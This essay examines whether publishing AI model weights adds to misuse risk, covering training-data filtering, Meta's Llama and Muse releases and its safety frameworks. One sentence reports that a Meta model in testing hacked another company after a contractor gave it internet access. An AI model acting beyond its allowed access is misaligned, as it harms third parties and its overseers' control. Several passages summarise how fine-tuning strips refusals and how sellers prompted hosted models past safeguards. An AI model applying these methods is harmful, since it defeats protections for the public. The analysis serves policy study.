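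It is harder to give a model knowledge it lacks than to remove its refusals. A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour. If the model never learned the facts, someone has to find them, collect them in a usable form and train the model on them. The biology dataset in this experiment and the related tests cost more than $200,000, according to the dataset's makers, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues thought this need for good data might be the real obstacle. They admitted that 10,000 training steps is not a large amount, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost.

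Filtering training data does little to make refusals more durable, because a model can pick up a willingness to insult people or obey harmful requests from many kinds of text, whereas a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data.

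Filtered models can still use dangerous information that a user gives them, for example through a web search. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. But a model might still make the document much easier to understand and apply, and Casper and colleagues list this as a question nobody has properly tested.

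### A contrary result from gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology, so the cut seemed to have had no substantial effect.

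This doesn't refute the other experiment. A fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still appear in about ten after a developer halves the collection, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed nearly everything their list caught. But they used small models that were uncompetitive for their size, and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. It is uncertain whether their method would work as well on a model people would want to use, especially since larger models may learn a fact from fewer mentions. Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They complained that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods.

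Developers are adopting these techniques anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gpt-oss as one major release that uses them, but describes their effectiveness against real attackers as uncertain.

### When attack and defence need the same skills

Most of the good results on filtering concern biology, where a developer can remove a fairly distinct body of knowledge. Cybersecurity is much less suited to it. Bhatt and colleagues gave the example of a script that encrypts a user's home directory, which someone might run to protect their own privacy or to hold another person's files to ransom. The code is the same either way, so filtering by content can't separate the two uses.

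The same is true of finding flaws in software, which is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting them. If Meta removed everything about exploitation from a model's training data, the model would probably do worse on AutoPatchBench, the test Meta created to encourage better tools for defenders. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive uses.

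Removing the specialist material might not be enough. In Meta's 2024 tests, models that were better at coding in general were also better at exploiting flaws. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss hacking exercises, it never refused, so they had no refusals to remove. Extra training on such exercises barely improved its results, because most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Developers are working hard to correct those weaknesses for commercial reasons, and correcting them will probably make models better at hacking too. Few users of a coding assistant would notice if it knew nothing about virology, but they probably would notice a filter strict enough to prevent hacking, because it would also make the assistant worse at programming.

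## Whether open release adds to the danger, and what Meta now holds back

Some supporters of open release accept that a determined attacker can leave out Llama Guard and train away a model's refusals. They point out that closed models have similar weaknesses and that a release may add little to what attackers can already do. Zuckerberg has argued that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do. Meta has started to keep its most capable models to itself.

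### Closed models lose their safeguards too

Many companies that keep a model's weights private still let customers fine-tune it. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a modified copy on its own servers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, describes how easily customers can remove a model's refusals this way. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and bomb-making instructions, although the examples had not covered those tasks. Ten examples also worked on the chat version of Llama 2.

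The team then wrote examples that moderation tools did not flag and that only taught the model to be more obedient, and 10 to 100 of these were enough. Even popular, harmless datasets weakened the refusals somewhat, so an honest customer could damage them by accident. Henderson and colleagues concluded that removing safeguards was "just as easy and affordable" for closed models, and advised policymakers to focus on how people use models rather than on whether the weights are public.

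The experiments show how easy the attack is, but critics of open release care more about what the developer can do afterwards. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo never receives the modified model, so OpenAI can screen its answers, repeat the safety training, delete the copy or stop offering fine-tuning. Transformer considered the power to ban users even more important than the power to patch the model. Henderson and colleagues partly agreed. They thought closed models might be easier to protect in future, though customers would lose some privacy if companies inspected all customer data.

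A company has to notice abuse before it can act, and a banned user may open another account. But these measures still make an attacker spend time and money, while a modified copy of Llama keeps working for as long as its owner has the file. The Stanford results give good reason to distrust claims that closed models are safe, but they are weaker evidence that publishing weights makes no difference.

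### The test of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a test with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
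3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing, the analyst has to show that an open model leads to more successful fraud. Showing that it can write a convincing email isn't enough, because criminals could already write or buy one, and spam filters check emails regardless of who wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, and that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most threats. The evidence was clearer for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

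NTIA used a similar standard in its July 2024 report and compared open models with closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but also too little to rule out restrictions in the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

The test is useful because an answer that sounds dangerous may be no more harmful than the information in a library book. But proof of harm may emerge only after a model's release, when a regulator can still restrict the next model but not existing copies of the current one.

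### What the known misuse of Llama added

Most of the recorded cases involve early Llama models. Transformer cited researchers at Indiana University who had found many AI hacking tools on the dark web, often running on versions of Llama 2 without its safeguards. Criminals with little skill can buy these tools for help with malware and fraud, though they already had other options, such as ready-made malware. The researchers also found sellers whose services ran on hosted models, including OpenAI's, and used prompts to get around the models' refusals.

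Criminals therefore didn't need Llama to run a chat service. Llama probably made the business more dependable, since OpenAI could close a seller's account and Meta couldn't. That counts as added harm, but the existence of these services doesn't show how many more attacks succeeded because of them.

Two other cases in the article are harder to assess. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in a 2023 attack on a North American financial firm, but that does not establish what the model contributed. A ransomware criminal told another security firm that Llama had helped sort through stolen data. Many models could have done this, but with a hosted one the criminal would have had to send the stolen files to a company that might notice. A private copy let the criminal avoid sending the files to anyone, just as it lets a hospital keep confidential records in-house.

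In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. The case is strong evidence that the policy did not stop a foreign military from using Llama. It is only weak evidence that releasing the model added to the danger, because China had its own capable AI companies, some of which published their weights, and a small model from 2023 probably gave its military little that it couldn't have obtained at home.

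These cases suggest that early Llama models added a modest amount of harm, mainly by giving criminals privacy and a service nobody could cut off. But misuse on private computers leaves few traces, so much of it is probably missing from the public record.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The finding for Llama 2 doesn't carry over to current models, which can do far more. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by spring 2027 an attacker will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of October 2026, and use it without the monitoring and bans that come with a hosted model. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but the harm from open models will grow as closed models improve.

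The marginal risk of any single release can still be small. On 15 October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open-weight model from an American laboratory. But Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that three Chinese open models beat it on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, with the best of them, Kimi K3, scoring 85 to Meta's 76.4. An attacker who wanted a downloadable coding model therefore already had better ones. Meta's model may add some risk, however, because it beat all the listed rivals on a test of using software tools, which matters for agents that act on their own.

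Comparing each release only with the models already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose the best open model lets novices succeed at some attack 10% of the time, and each new release raises this by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases the success rate is 30%. Comparing the whole series with a world without open models would show the increase. No single company can prevent it, though, and Meta could reasonably object to putting itself at a disadvantage by holding back models while its Chinese competitors publish theirs.

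### Whether strong actors can check weak ones

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional harm, which nobody running the system wants, from intentional harm by bad actors. According to TIME's summary, his argument about unintentional harm was much the same as Meta's case for Llama 2, except that he cited the security record of open-source software. On intentional harm, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from powerful states, whose spies could steal the weights.

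This argument assumes that defenders have models at least as good as the attackers'. Open release ensures this, but giving everyone hosted access would achieve much the same and would also let the host ban attackers. The argument also assumes that defenders have more computing power. Governments and large companies do, but criminals can attack a small hospital or town council that depends on others for protection.

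The hardest premise to defend is that this extra computing power turns into protection quickly enough. After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware. Two months later, the attack spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals because many computers had not received the update. AI can speed up finding and fixing flaws, but it does less for a hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment to install an update.

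The argument applies even less well to biological attacks. Someone who designs a dangerous pathogen has to succeed only once, while defenders may have to develop a treatment, test it on people and distribute it. More computers would shorten only part of that process.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Its central idea is a balance of power. If only one person had a superhuman AI for cybersecurity, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expected defenders to strengthen every system. He cited Hugging Face, which had recently used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. That example supports the claim that defenders benefit from open models, but the thought experiment leaves out the period when attackers already have the new model and most systems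 still have their old flaws.

For that period, Zuckerberg proposed in the essay that laboratories give the government early versions of new models, before training ends, so that its engineers could start strengthening critical systems. This would help only if attackers didn't get the same model at once, so it fits delaying the release of weights better than publishing them immediately. On biological weapons, he noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He added that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear, but a change then would come too late for open-weight models already in circulation.

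Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared access to open AI matters for protecting systems such as voting infrastructure, but thought Zuckerberg's vision mainly served Meta. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI. Aguirre asked how Meta expected to control far more capable systems when one of its models had recently hacked another company. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), that model was still in testing, and a contractor had given it internet access. The incident is more relevant to whether Meta can control its own models than to whether publishing weights helps attackers.

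### How Meta came to withhold its best models

A developer can accept all these objections and still defend open release by holding back the models that are too dangerous. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg declined to promise open weights for every future model and said that Meta would not release a model openly if a change in its abilities made doing so irresponsible.

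Meta turned the reservation into a procedure in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. The procedure starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a large biological attack, and works back to the abilities someone would need to cause them. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but would not be enough to make the attack possible, Meta would rate the risk as high and withhold the model until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

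That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) saw this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with the stricter *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI.

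Meta released the first Muse Spark model the same month and kept its weights private. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that signs of elevated risk, including biological risk, appeared early in training, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in its assistant, Meta AI. That conclusion covers a service where Meta controls the filters, so it doesn't show that the weights would be safe to publish.

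Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark. Its Apache 2.0 licence sets almost no limits on use. Fortune reported that Meta also planned at the time to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. When Meta released version 1.3 in September, it still planned to publish 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

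In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. It had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, that week and kept it closed. Wang explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives the reasons as "security and performance", while *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (Sina, 2026) gives them as safety and the limits of capability.

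The reference to performance makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg suggested that companies with closed models might warn about open ones because they have an interest in selling access. Meta is now developing paid products, so the same suspicion applies to it.

Meta's assessment of Muse Wonder provides better evidence for a safety reason. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Meta can keep those safeguards on when the model runs on its own servers. If it published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the assessment without them would apply.

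Sina contrasted Wang's remark with a podcast five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them. The two statements conflict less if Zuckerberg meant the same thing as in the August essay, which warned about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves. A hosted model that the public can use doesn't quite fit that description, but the company hosting it still decides who may use it and for what, which is the kind of central control Zuckerberg had warned against.

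### What came with Muse Spark Open

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Meta said it had also evaluated the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in the latest version of its framework. It published detailed results in the model card and promised a full report. As the August essay had announced, Meta's independent directors also have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them.

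Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tested the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Only such a test would show whether a modified copy also stays below the thresholds.

Meta's announcement did not name Llama Guard or any other filter. The model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), recommends "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case" and leaves the choice to the deployer. According to the card, the extra training is meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without such guardrails. The assumption that the model may run without guardrails is more realistic than the one Meta's researchers had made about Llama 3.

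The extra training should help against casual misuse, and Lambert estimated that it lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. But Meta also encourages developers to fine-tune Muse Spark Open, and Henderson and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The model's size may provide some protection. It has 816 billion weights and needs about a terabyte of memory, and Meta demonstrated it running on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many people will therefore use it through hosting companies, which can run a filter and ban customers. A well-funded attacker, however, can buy or rent the hardware.

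Meta also wrote a new licence that prohibits military use, among other things. The Llama licence had a similar ban when Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT.

### Concession or completion

Withholding Muse Wonder is consistent with what Zuckerberg said in 2024, so Meta can fairly claim that it always meant to publish only models it considered safe enough. Meta made that position more precise in its framework and put it into practice with the Muse releases.

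By not publishing Muse Wonder, Meta comes close to conceding the critics' factual point about the tools. If Llama Guard and safety training could keep a dangerous model safe in anyone's hands, Meta could have published Muse Wonder with both. Its own assessment instead relies on safeguards that work while Meta runs the model. Meta's practice now fits Transformer's view of open release fairly well, although Wang's public explanation was brief and mixed safety with performance.

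Holding back the best model also protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for cybersecurity, that could take about half a year.
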